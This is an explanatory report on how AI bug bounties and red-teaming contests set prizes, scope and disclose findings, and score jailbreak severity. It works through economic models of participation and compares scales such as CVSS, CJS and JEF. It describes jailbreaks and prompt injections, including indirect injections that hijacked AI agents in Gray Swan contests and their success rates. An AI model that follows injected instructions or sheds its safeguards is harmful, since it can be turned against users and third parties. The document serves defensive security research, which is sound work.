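# Setting prizes and disclosing severity in AI bug bounties and red-teaming contests

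## What does an organiser choose, and what does a participant weigh up?

AI developers, and some of the government institutes that test their products, pay outsiders to make AI systems misbehave so that they can learn of flaws before anyone exploits them. An outsider may look for a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, or attempt a prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the emails or web pages an AI agent reads in the hope that the agent follows them. Some organisers offer a bounty, a standing promise to pay for each qualifying flaw, usually to the first person who reports it. Others hold a red-teaming contest, a timed event in which people attack AI systems for prizes and the organiser often ranks them against each other.

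The idea of AI bounties came from software security. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, by Walshe and Simpson, reports that HackerOne and similar platforms listed more than 200 public bounty programmes by July 2019, and that hackers had found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities through HackerOne since 2013. In April 2020 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, proposed "bias and safety bounties" for AI, because people outside a developer had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for such problems and report them. It asked developers to run pilots, and left open how to set pay for different severities, when to disclose findings and how to avoid perverse incentives. *AI Safety Bounties*, which Patrick Levermore wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2023, recorded only two trials, a bias bounty run by Twitter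 in 2021 and a ChatGPT feedback contest run by OpenAI in 2022. Levermore thought the idea worth trying in several forms, from small prizes awarded by a lab's own judges to awards of up to $1 million for showing that a model had a dangerous capability that auditors had defined in advance. His expectations were modest, though, because a company can usually patch a software bug, whereas fixing a fault in a model's behaviour may have to wait for the next model.

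### Paying per flaw and paying by rank

Under a bounty, a hunter's pay depends on the flaw, so someone who reports a critical vulnerability earns the critical rate however many other flaws people report. A rival can reduce that pay only by reporting the same flaw first, because duplicates normally earn nothing. The organiser does not know its total bill in advance.

In a ranked contest, the organiser sets the total prize money in advance, and participants enter without knowing whether they will win any of it. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, challenged people to get prompt injections past an AI email assistant. It drew 621 people in 224 teams for a pool of $10,000, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), a post from Microsoft's security response centre (MSRC). Four teams won prizes. The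 top two had each solved 36 levels and the next two 35, so much of the order depended on bonus points for solving a level early or solving one that few others had.

Many events mix the two methods. In one contest on Gray Swan's red-teaming platform, the top 20 entrants earned $500 each, and each of five models had a separate $3,000 pool, split equally among all successful breaks of that model. Participants broke the weakest model 1,723 times, earning $1.74 per break, and the toughest 271 times, earning $11.07 per break. A shared pool rewards every success, as a bounty does, but each success reduces the payment for the others.

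Whichever method the organiser picks, most people earn nothing. Rethink Priorities reported that fewer than 1 per cent of HackerOne accounts have ever earned a cash prize. That share understates the odds for anyone who tries, because it includes people who signed up and never searched. The odds in contests are also poor. OpenAI's 2022 contest drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes, each of $500 in credits for its own services. Even people who find flaws may earn nothing, because bounties don't pay for duplicates or flaws outside the rules, and contests pay only the top places.

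Skill makes the split more uneven. In software bounties, a small elite submits the most and best reports and collects most of the money, according to *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), a digest of academic work on the market for bugs by the security firm Trail of Bits. AI contests look similar. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an event with 464 entrants and a $40,000 pool in which a few skilled people seem to have had a disproportionate influence on the results. Economists call such an event an all-pay contest: everyone spends effort, but only the winners receive anything for it. Bounty hunters are in much the same position, since they receive nothing for time spent on an unsuccessful search.

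### What the organiser decides

The organiser first decides how large the prizes will be and how to split them among winners. Top prizes are now large. OpenAI will pay up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical finding in its security programme, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* page describes an elaborate split of $171,800 in prizes for a 2025 contest. Half went to leaderboards that ranked people by their number of successful attacks, and the overall leaderboard paid down to 100th place. Another $45,000 went to shared pools. The rest rewarded people who were first to break a model in every required way, people who found models refusing harmless requests, and newcomers.

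An organiser also chooses how to divide rewards among types of flaw. A severity weight is the number or tier that turns a type of flaw into points or money, and an organiser can set it to zero by ruling that type out of scope. AI companies often do this. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 40 per cent paid bounties and 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws. Jailbreaks were in scope in only 27 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for model extraction, the theft of a model by querying it. A hunter who specialises in jailbreaks would therefore earn nothing at most of these firms, however large the advertised prize.

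The organiser also controls information. Its disclosure policy is the rule, fixed in advance, for what it tells participants and when, and the main items are these:

- The severity weights. An organiser can publish a full price list, or keep some of it back. Microsoft's bonus for rarely solved levels was a weight that nobody could calculate until the contest ended, because it depended on what the other teams managed.
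- Known weaknesses, meaning flaws or soft areas of the model that the organiser is aware of before anyone starts. Telling people about them can spare wasted work, and can also show them where to push. Microsoft went some way in this direction by telling teams which defence they faced on each level.
- Rivals' progress. Gray Swan ran live leaderboards, so entrants could see who was ahead, but forbade them to share successful attacks until 30 days after the event.

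### What the organiser wants

The best settings depend on the organiser's aim. A developer may want to know whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. The developer then cares only about the chance that at least one person succeeds, so duplicate finds add nothing. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) builds its model around this aim and contrasts it with those of earlier contest theory. One was total effort, the sum of everyone's work, which would suit a developer that wants many attacks to train on. Another was the quality of the best entry, as in a research tournament where the organiser uses only the winning idea.

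Security teams usually want something closer to a weighted total of the flaws found, since ten trivial flaws do not make up for one grave one. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) assign each possible flaw its own value to the organiser, whose payoff is the total value of the flaws people find minus the prizes.

An organiser may also want to measure how models compare. The comparison is fair only if the models face similar pressure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the same $171,800 contest, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and compares the models by the share of attacks that succeeded. OpenAI's o3 was added to the contest late, which may have inflated its score, according to the paper.

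These aims favour different designs. If every successful attack earned the same, participants would concentrate on the weakest model, and the organiser would get many attacks but a poor comparison between models. Gray Swan's rules discouraged this by counting only one break per person for each combination of model and target behaviour. The choice between one prize and several also depends on the aim. In *Crowdsearch*, a single prize gives the best chance of finding the flaw, but it is not necessarily best for an organiser that also cares how much it pays out.

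### What the participant weighs up

A participant weighs their private valuation of winning against their search cost. The private valuation is what winning is worth to them in cash, reputation, access or satisfaction, and only they know it. The search cost is what they give up to search, whether or not they win. Gersbach and colleagues include in this cost the time spent understanding the system, the work of building an attack, and the income lost by not working on another bounty.

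In HackerOne's survey of hackers on its platform, 85 per cent said they hacked to learn, 76 per cent for bounties and 62 per cent to advance a career (*The 2021 Hacker Report*, 2021). *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives* (2023), which draws on two surveys and 24 interviews, puts money first, both as a general motive and when hunters choose between programmes. Both findings can be true because HackerOne counted how many people held each motive, and respondents could name several, whereas hunters in the second study were asked how important each factor was.

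The reasoning is easier to follow with symbols, which keep the same meaning from here on and come mostly from *Crowdsearch*:

- V is the prize.
- W is what the finding is worth to the organiser.
- c is one person's search cost.
- q is the chance that a person who searches finds the flaw.
- n is the number of people the organiser invites.

Take a single flaw and a single prize. If several people find the flaw, the organiser picks one of them at random to receive V, which stands in for the luck of reporting first. Let k be the number who actually search, out of the n invited. Each of them misses with probability 1 − q, so the chance that somebody finds the flaw is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Whenever somebody finds it, exactly one searcher wins, and all k have the same chance of being that one. So a searcher's chance of winning is

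p = (1 − (1 − q)^k) / k.

A person who cares only about cash takes part if their search cost, c, is no more than p × V, the entry threshold. This threshold falls as more rivals search, because p falls.

Suppose an organiser invites three people (n = 3), each with a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw (q = 0.2). The people and their numbers are invented. The professional is a security consultant who wants cash and would give up $2,000 of other work to take part. The student would give up $300 of shifts and wants a reputation, so a win on the CV is worth $1,500 on top of the prize. Organisers try to attract people like this. Gray Swan, for example, promises that its weekly challenge, *Proving Ground*, will give participants a track record that gets them hired. The hobbyist searches for fun and values evenings spent this way at $50 more than any other use of them, so the search cost is negative.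 Gersbach and colleagues allow for such people in their model, and one of the LLMail-Inject prizewinners described the contest as "like solving a puzzle".

The student gains a reputation only by winning, so reputation adds to V, and the hobbyist has fun whether or not they win, so fun is subtracted from c. If each of them guesses correctly who else will search, they behave as follows.

| | Value of winning | Search cost c | Small prize, V = $500 | Large prize, V = $20,000 |
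|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | V | $2,000 | Stays out: could expect $81 | Searches: expects $3,253 |
| Student | V + $1,500 | $300 | Searches: expects $360 | Searches: expects $3,497 |
| Hobbyist | V | −$50 | Searches: expects $90 | Searches: expects $3,253 |

With no prize, only the hobbyist searches, and the chance of finding the flaw is 20 per cent. A $500 prize also attracts the student and raises the chance to 36 per cent. A $20,000 prize attracts the professional as well and raises it to 49 per cent. Any prize from about $170 to $12,300 attracts only the hobbyist and the student, so raising the prize within that range doesn't improve the chance. Under the $20,000 prize, the organiser can expect to pay out $9,760, two-thirds of it to the student and the hobbyist, who would both have searched for a $500 prize.

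The organiser gains W − V if somebody finds the flaw and nothing otherwise, so with these numbers it should prefer a $20,000 prize to a $500 one only if W, the value of the finding, exceeds about $75,000. This assumes that the professional is no more likely to find the flaw than the other participants. Participants' skill can matter as much as their number. If the professional finds the flaw half the time, the large prize raises the chance of discovery to 68 per cent and is worth offering once W exceeds about $42,000.

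Rethink Priorities expected prizes of $100 to $10,000 to attract mainly people who would take part for fun, and expected skilled people to need larger sums and precise criteria. The results of OpenAI's 2022 contest are partly consistent with this. One researcher thought OpenAI's researchers learned nothing of value from any of the 1,500 entries, but attributed this mainly to mistakes in how the company set up the contest, so small prizes may not be the reason.

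A real organiser doesn't know the figures in the table, so it must choose V by guessing how many people of each type there are. It can also direct some of the money to one type, as Gray Swan did when it set aside $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to carry out a successful attack. Such a payment can persuade a student to take part and costs the organiser at most $5,000, whereas raising the main prize would mean paying everyone more.

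## What do AI bounties and contests pay, and how do they score severity?

The worked example used invented prizes. In late 2026, the real prizes offered for a single finding ranged from $250, the minimum in OpenAI's safety programme, to about $172,000, the maximum in its security programme.

Much of that spread arises because developers run separate programmes for different kinds of flaw. OpenAI has three. Its security bounty covers ordinary software vulnerabilities, and Help Net Security reported the bounty's new rates in November 2026. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) announced in March 2026 in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, covers ways of abusing its AI products that may not count as security vulnerabilities. Its Bio Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) made ongoing in July 2026 in *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, pays for universal jailbreaks that get past the safeguards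 on dangerous biology.

The table takes the terms of Anthropic's biology bounty and Google's AI programme from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. Both contests in the table ran on Gray Swan's platform. The earlier one is the 2025 agent challenge, and the later one is covered in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, a Fortune article by Kahn (2026). A dash marks a term missing from these descriptions.

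| Programme | Prize | Who may enter | What counts as a win | Published scoring | Secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, $100,000 for an exceptional one, about $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers | A security vulnerability in an OpenAI product | Reward ranges by severity, bonuses, sample payouts | Responsible disclosure |
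| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | $250 to $7,500 | The public | Abuse of a product that causes material harm and has a clear fix | Eligibility rules; OpenAI decides the amount | — |
| OpenAI biology bounty | $50,000, less for partial wins | Applicants OpenAI accepts | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | Pass or fail; OpenAI decides partial awards | Non-disclosure agreement |
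| Anthropic biology bounty | Up to $35,000 | Invited people and accepted applicants with relevant experience | A new jailbreak that draws detailed answers to set harmful questions | The maximum and the kind of test | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | No sum announced | Security researchers | A way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Draft severity scale | — |
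| Google AI programme | Up to $20,000 | The public | Harmful actions, data leaks, model theft and similar; not jailbreaks | Reward rises with type of flaw and importance of product | — |
| Gray Swan agent challenge, 2025 | $171,800 in total | The public | Making an AI agent break its policies | Full prize split, live leaderboards | No sharing of attacks until 30 days after the event |
| Gray Swan contest, October 2026 | $300,000 in total | The public | Hijacking an AI agent through content it reads | — | — |

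### What developers will pay for

OpenAI's security bounty is the easiest to take apart, because the company published sample payouts. A flaw's severity sets a base amount, and three bonuses multiply it. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the factors for the largest sample payout: 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The total, for a researcher on the top loyalty tier, is $171,925. Loyalty must therefore be worth another 1.15, since

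$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, OpenAI used to value a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account at $6,500 and now values it at $51,577, which is the $30,000 maximum for a critical flaw multiplied by all three bonuses. A newcomer who found the same flaw in an old feature and reported it in the ordinary way would get at most $30,000. That is still a large rise from $6,500, and Help Net Security reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days if they would have been higher under the new rates.

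None of the bonuses depends on how much harm the flaw could do. The bonus for good reports rewards saving engineers time, the loyalty bonus gives hunters a reason to come back, and the bonus for new features steers them towards code that few people have examined. The severity tier affects the payment more than any of the bonuses. Punto Informatico reports that the security firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. It also gives a flaw that lets someone read users' messages as an example of the exceptional tier, worth up to $100,000. The two flaws may have differed in reach or in how hard they were to exploit, but the tier a reviewer picks can still change the payment twentyfold.

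According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500, a quarter of what a critical flaw in ChatGPT can earn before bonuses. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its controls on automated or suspended accounts. Each report must include clear steps for dealing with the problem, and ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes a rule that excludes requests for general product improvements.

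That condition helps explain why jailbreaks are out of scope. The programme's rules, as quoted in the Forum post, describe cases of models producing forbidden content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Levermore had pointed to the same difficulty in 2023. OpenAI accepts some findings outside its list case by case, if they have a direct path to harm and a discrete remedy. It pays for jailbreaks only in private campaigns on particular dangers, mainly biology.

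Those campaigns have become more generous. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten test questions answered with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize, cut the test to five questions and dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.5 terms paid the full reward only for the first true universal jailbreak, and left any award for later ones to OpenAI's discretion. They also put every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement, which, together with vetting, is likely to reduce participation.

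Anthropic's maximum reward for similar work has also risen. According to the Forum post, it was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025, in a programme open for about a week, and is now $35,000. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, calls Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks a bug bounty, but Anthropic's announcements invite researchers to submit jailbreaks for review and don't mention a reward.

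Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounties and sets rewards for other flaws using two scales. One ranks the type of flaw, with harmful actions and theft of sensitive data at the top. The other ranks the product, so the same flaw earns more in Google Search than in the research assistant NotebookLM. Only a top-ranked flaw in a top-ranked product can earn $20,000. A 2025 comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, found that Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues and that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no programme for flaws in their models.

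### The 50 per cent rule

For prompt injections and the data leaks they cause, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. The programme's general standard is looser. Issues must be "consistently reproducible", but a rule quoted in the Forum post allows less reliable exploits if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

The rule makes sense for the people doing triage, the work of checking, scoring and sorting reports. Let r be the chance that an attack works on any one attempt. Someone who repeats it t times will see it work at least once with probability

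1 − (1 − r)^t.

If r, the chance that a single attempt reproduces the flaw, is 0.5, four attempts give a 94 per cent chance of confirming the report. If r is 0.05, a reviewer needs 45 attempts to reach 90 per cent, and failing to reproduce the flaw in ten attempts is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The formula also applies to an attacker, who can try 45 times too. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page doesn't need to repeat the attack, because if 1,000 agents read the page and the attack works on 5 per cent of them, it hijacks about 50. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports how repeated attempts affected results on the benchmark that came out of Gray Swan's 2025 contest. With one attempt at each forbidden behaviour, attacks succeeded on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on close to 100 per cent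 for most models.

The Forum post argues that the 50 per cent bar is far too high and favours a much lower threshold, or even a single demonstrated case, because a group trying to build a weapon would need only one successful jailbreak. That argument is strongest for dangerous information, which a user can copy down once and keep, but such cases fall outside the Safety Bug Bounty. For prompt injection, the case for a lower bar depends on how many agents an attacker can reach. The rule filters out reports that take a lot of effort to check, some of which describe serious flaws.

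### Six paid reports

The same post criticises the Safety Bug Bounty, reporting that as of June 2026 the programme had paid for six vulnerabilities in total, with an average payout of $250 over the previous three months. The count starts in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI publicly announced the programme. The minimum payout is also $250, so every report paid in those three months earned the minimum.

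The author suggests three explanations. The one they find most likely is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. The others are that too few people know about the programme or are trying, and that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't check the last explanation because the company doesn't publish which reports it accepts or rejects, or why.

The author's preferred reading has some support from Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, who told Kahn that AI labs had made their models substantially more robust since 2024. But the programme's terms could produce the same numbers even if the systems were weaker. They exclude jailbreaks and unreliable prompt injections, and the pay is too low for some of the people best placed to find the flaws that do qualify. Even with no rivals, the professional in the earlier example could expect $1,500 from a $7,500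 prize and $50 from a $250 one, both less than the $2,000 that searching would cost. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many people searched and how many reports OpenAI turned down, as well as how many it paid for.

Several of the author's proposals would help with that. The author asks developers to publish examples of accepted and rejected findings with the reasons and the amounts paid, advertise the programmes inside their chatbots, and study whether the programmes make any difference. The author also asks for higher maximum rewards for especially grave findings, such as a model guiding someone without expertise through the whole process of making a weapon of mass destruction.

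### What Gray Swan's contests bought

Contests produce far more findings than bounties, at a far lower price each. The 2025 agent challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April, drew 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 made an AI agent break its policies. The agents had simulated tools, and the organisers hid which company's model was behind each one. Prizes totalled $171,800, or about $2.77 per success, though some of them rewarded speed.

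That price depends on what counts as a finding. Many successful attacks were variations on the same trick, and a large group worked on several models and behaviours with little change. The organisers filtered the successes with a stricter automated judge, sampled at most five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, and kept 4,700 for their benchmark, at about $37 each. Participants broke all 22 models on all 44 behaviours. If the organisers only wanted to know whether each of those 968 combinations could fail, they paid about $177 for each answer.

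All these figures exclude the cost of running the platform and judging entries, and most of what participants spent. If each attempt took one minute, the contest's participants worked 30,000 hours for less than $6 an hour in prizes. An all-pay contest can be this cheap because people who win nothing also supply attempts.

Judging at this scale had to be quick, so automated AI judges made the first decision on each entry. Experts from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that sponsored the contest, could review appeals. In the paper's account, prizes did not vary with harm, so an agent that leaked a private record and one that placed a forbidden order could earn the same credit. Participants had reason to look for easy breaks. Indirect prompt injections, hidden in data the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks in conversation.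 This matters little to an organiser building a benchmark, who can sort the attacks afterwards, but an organiser looking for the few most harmful failures would be paying mostly for other failures.

The October 2026 contest focused on indirect injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. The fund was larger and the task harder than in the platform's first contest, in September 2024, when entrants could break some models within minutes and usually the best-defended ones within about a day. The top performer then was a lawyer from Melbourne. Testing an agent now requires configuring a realistic environment and setting up the attack inside it, and Gray Swan co-founder Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people were both able and willing to do this.

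His remark is an insider's impression, without a count to support it. The only figure he gave points the other way, since the platform's Discord channel has held at about 15,000 members, though he said it would have shrunk without a lot of work by the company. Membership of a chat channel is a poor measure of skill, so his remark could still be right. He also thought an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the relaunched platform has beginners' challenges and training certificates. In the earlier model, harder targets raise the search cost c and lower the chance of success q, and training is an attempt to offset both effects.

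### How a flaw gets its severity rating

Software security has had a common severity scale for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, sorts its measures into base, threat, environmental and supplemental groups. The base group covers properties of the flaw that stay constant over time and between users, the threat group covers those that change over time, and the environmental group covers those particular to one user's systems. If threat or environmental values are missing, the calculation uses the worst case.

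In the previous version, 3.1, the base measures covered how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to act, and how the attack affects the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. ProperSky, an IT services firm, lists the severity bands as low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0.

Jailbreaks fit this scheme badly. A jailbreak can leave the attacked system undamaged, with no data lost or service interrupted, and still help the user harm someone else. How much it helps depends on what the user could already get from other tools. Those tools keep improving, so there is also no natural equivalent of the constant base group.

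In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft alternative, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing. On 12 June, the US government had put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a consistent way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

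The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's or significantly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
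- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to go from knowing the technique to having a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

Reviewers add up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one before. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for instance when a jailbreak has no near-term remedy or becomes more dangerous in combination with another. Among Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across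 many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless database example from common tutorials rates CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Anthropic stands to benefit from the rule about capability gain. In its tests of the Amazon bypass, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so on Anthropic's evidence the episode that took its models offline would probably have been rated CJS-0 or close to it. The rule is still sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. An industry-wide proposal has since adopted the same baseline.

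That proposal is the Jailbreak Rating Framework of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it has four components much like Anthropic's, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Severity and likelihood add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker little can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find and use. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

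The bounty platform 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks that work on many companies' models, uses a different method. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* works out a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of developers whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of models. RT, for "retargetability", is the share of forbidden subjects the jailbreak can be used for. FD, for fidelity, is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. 0DIN considers a jailbreak for a bounty only if its output scores at least 70 per cent on standard tests for drugs, a nerve agent and anthrax, and at least 80 per cent on a test for copying a copyrighted book. The technique must also work on at least one model outside the Grok, Mistral and Command R families, which 0DIN considers too prone to break their own policies.

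### One finding on two scales

JEF and CJS can produce completely different severity ratings for the same jailbreak. Suppose a hunter finds one that works on 12 of 15 models, from five of six developers, and on four of the five kinds of cybersecurity task that the organiser tests. The output is accurate and detailed, with an average quality of 85 out of 100, but all of it concerns old software flaws that any free scanner detects, and the jailbreak fails on everything that would give an attacker something new.

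Suppose also that the organiser pays $500 for a low rating, $2,000 for medium, $7,500 for high and $30,000 for critical, and borrows the CVSS bands to turn JEF scores into labels. These prices are invented, and Anthropic proposed its scale to guide how developers respond to jailbreaks, with no mention of pay. The JEF score is

10 × (0.25 × 0.833 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.85) = 8.2,

which is high, so the hunter earns $7,500. On Anthropic's scale the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0, and the hunter earns nothing.

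A different jailbreak might work on only one of the 15 models and for a single task, but produce output that reveals a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Even with perfect fidelity, its JEF score would be 3.5, which is low and pays $500. Anthropic gives almost exactly this case as a reason for reviewers to raise a jailbreak's level, however narrow the technique. If they raised it to critical, the hunter would earn $30,000.

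The scales differ because they suit different buyers. JEF puts 40 per cent of its weight on how many developers and models a jailbreak affects, which is useful to a platform that deals with many companies. A single developer has less reason to pay more for a jailbreak that also works on its competitors' models. CJS measures what an attacker gains, which is closer to what a developer or a government fears.

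If an organiser used CJS to set payouts, though, its discoverability score would lower the pay for techniques that were harder to find. A hunter who spent months on a technique would get no points for discoverability, while one who stumbled on an obvious technique would get full marks. A hunter could also raise the rating by publishing the technique, because public techniques score highest. The organiser would do better to drop discoverability or score it as it stood when the report arrived.

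A jailbreak's CJS level can also fall over time, while its JEF score stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same output today has a capability gain of zero because every scanner detects the flaw. JEF has no term for what other tools can do, so its score would not change. If a bounty paid by the CJS level at the date of the report, a hunter could work on a jailbreak for a month and lose the whole reward because another company had released a model that does the same thing without a jailbreak.

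## How large should a prize be?

An organiser can rank flaws by severity and still not know how much to pay for the worst of them. The earlier comparison of a $500 prize with a $20,000 one relied on knowing the search costs of the professional, the student and the hobbyist. In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach and colleagues replace these known costs with a distribution of costs and use it to work out who will search, how likely a flaw is to be found, and which prize is best for the organiser.

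### Who decides to search

The organiser invites n people to look for one flaw. Each person knows their own search cost but only the distribution of everyone else's. F(c) is the share of people whose cost is c or less. The prize V, the chance of success q and the random draw among finders work as before.

The invited people all face the same odds, so under mild conditions they share one entry threshold, c*. Four steps lead to it:

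1. An invited person searches with probability F(c*), and both searches and succeeds with probability qF(c*).
2. All n people fail with probability (1 − qF(c*))^n, so the chance that somebody finds the flaw is 1 − (1 − qF(c*))^n.
3. The winner is equally likely to be any of the n people, so each wins with 1/n of that chance. Only searchers can win, so dividing by F(c*) gives a searcher's chance of winning: p = [1 − (1 − qF(c*))^n] / (nF(c*)).
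4. A person exactly at the threshold gains nothing on average by searching, so c* = V × p.

A higher threshold means more rivals and a smaller p, which is why step 4 has a single solution.

Take two invited people, a one-in-two chance of success (q = 0.5), and costs that run evenly from 0 to 1, so that F(c) = c. One unit could stand for $10,000. Step 3 gives p = 1/2 − c*/8, and putting that into step 4 gives

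c* = V / (2 + V/4).

If the finding is worth W = 3 to the organiser, its average payoff is (3 − V) times the chance of a find.

| Prize V | Entry threshold c* | Chance of a find | Average payout | Organiser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 22% | 0.11 | 0.554 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.790 |
| 1.26 | 0.544 | 47% | 0.59 | 0.818 |
| 1.5 | 0.632 | 53% | 0.80 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 64% | 1.28 | 0.640 |

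The payoff peaks at a prize of about V = 1.26. Raising the prize from 1.26 to 2 adds 17 percentage points to the chance of a find but more than doubles the average payout.

The payout grows so fast because everyone competes for the same prize, whatever their cost. The average payout equals the threshold cost multiplied by the average number of searchers. At the best prize the threshold is about 0.545, and a person right at it raises the organiser's expected benefit by about 1.09, which is W multiplied by the chance that this person finds the flaw and the other doesn't. Attracting that person costs the organiser the same amount: 0.545 to cover their search and another 0.545 in extra reward for searchers with lower costs, who would have taken part anyway. Above this threshold, each new searcher costs the organiser more than they add.

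An organiser that also cared about participants' gains, as a public body might, would treat that extra reward as a transfer and offer about 2.18. The best prize for a self-interested organiser would be the same if a finding were worth 6 to it instead of 3.

The payoff is fairly flat near its peak, so small errors in V do little harm, but an organiser can be badly wrong about W. If it believes a finding is worth 6 when the truth is 3, it offers 2.18 and loses a third of the possible payoff. With the opposite mistake, it loses 13 per cent. Gersbach and colleagues assume that the organiser knows W, which for a security flaw depends on who else might find it. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, model a race between researchers and attackers for the same severe flaws. They point out that a company can see its reports, processing times and payouts from its records,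 but not what an exploit is worth to an attacker, which it needs to know to estimate the damage that a bounty prevents.

### Why more people can find less

Inviting one more person adds a chance of success, but it also adds competition, which lowers everyone's cost threshold for searching. Gersbach and colleagues give an example in which the second effect is larger. Most people have costs close to 1, a few talented people have much lower costs, the prize is 1, and anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw. The chance that someone finds it is 31.1 per cent with two invited people and 29.2 per cent with three.

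Inviting a third person lowers the threshold only slightly, from 0.915 to 0.895, but so many people have costs between those values that each invitee's chance of searching falls from 17 to 11 per cent. The chance of a find is lowest with four people and exceeds its two-person level only once the organiser has invited nine.

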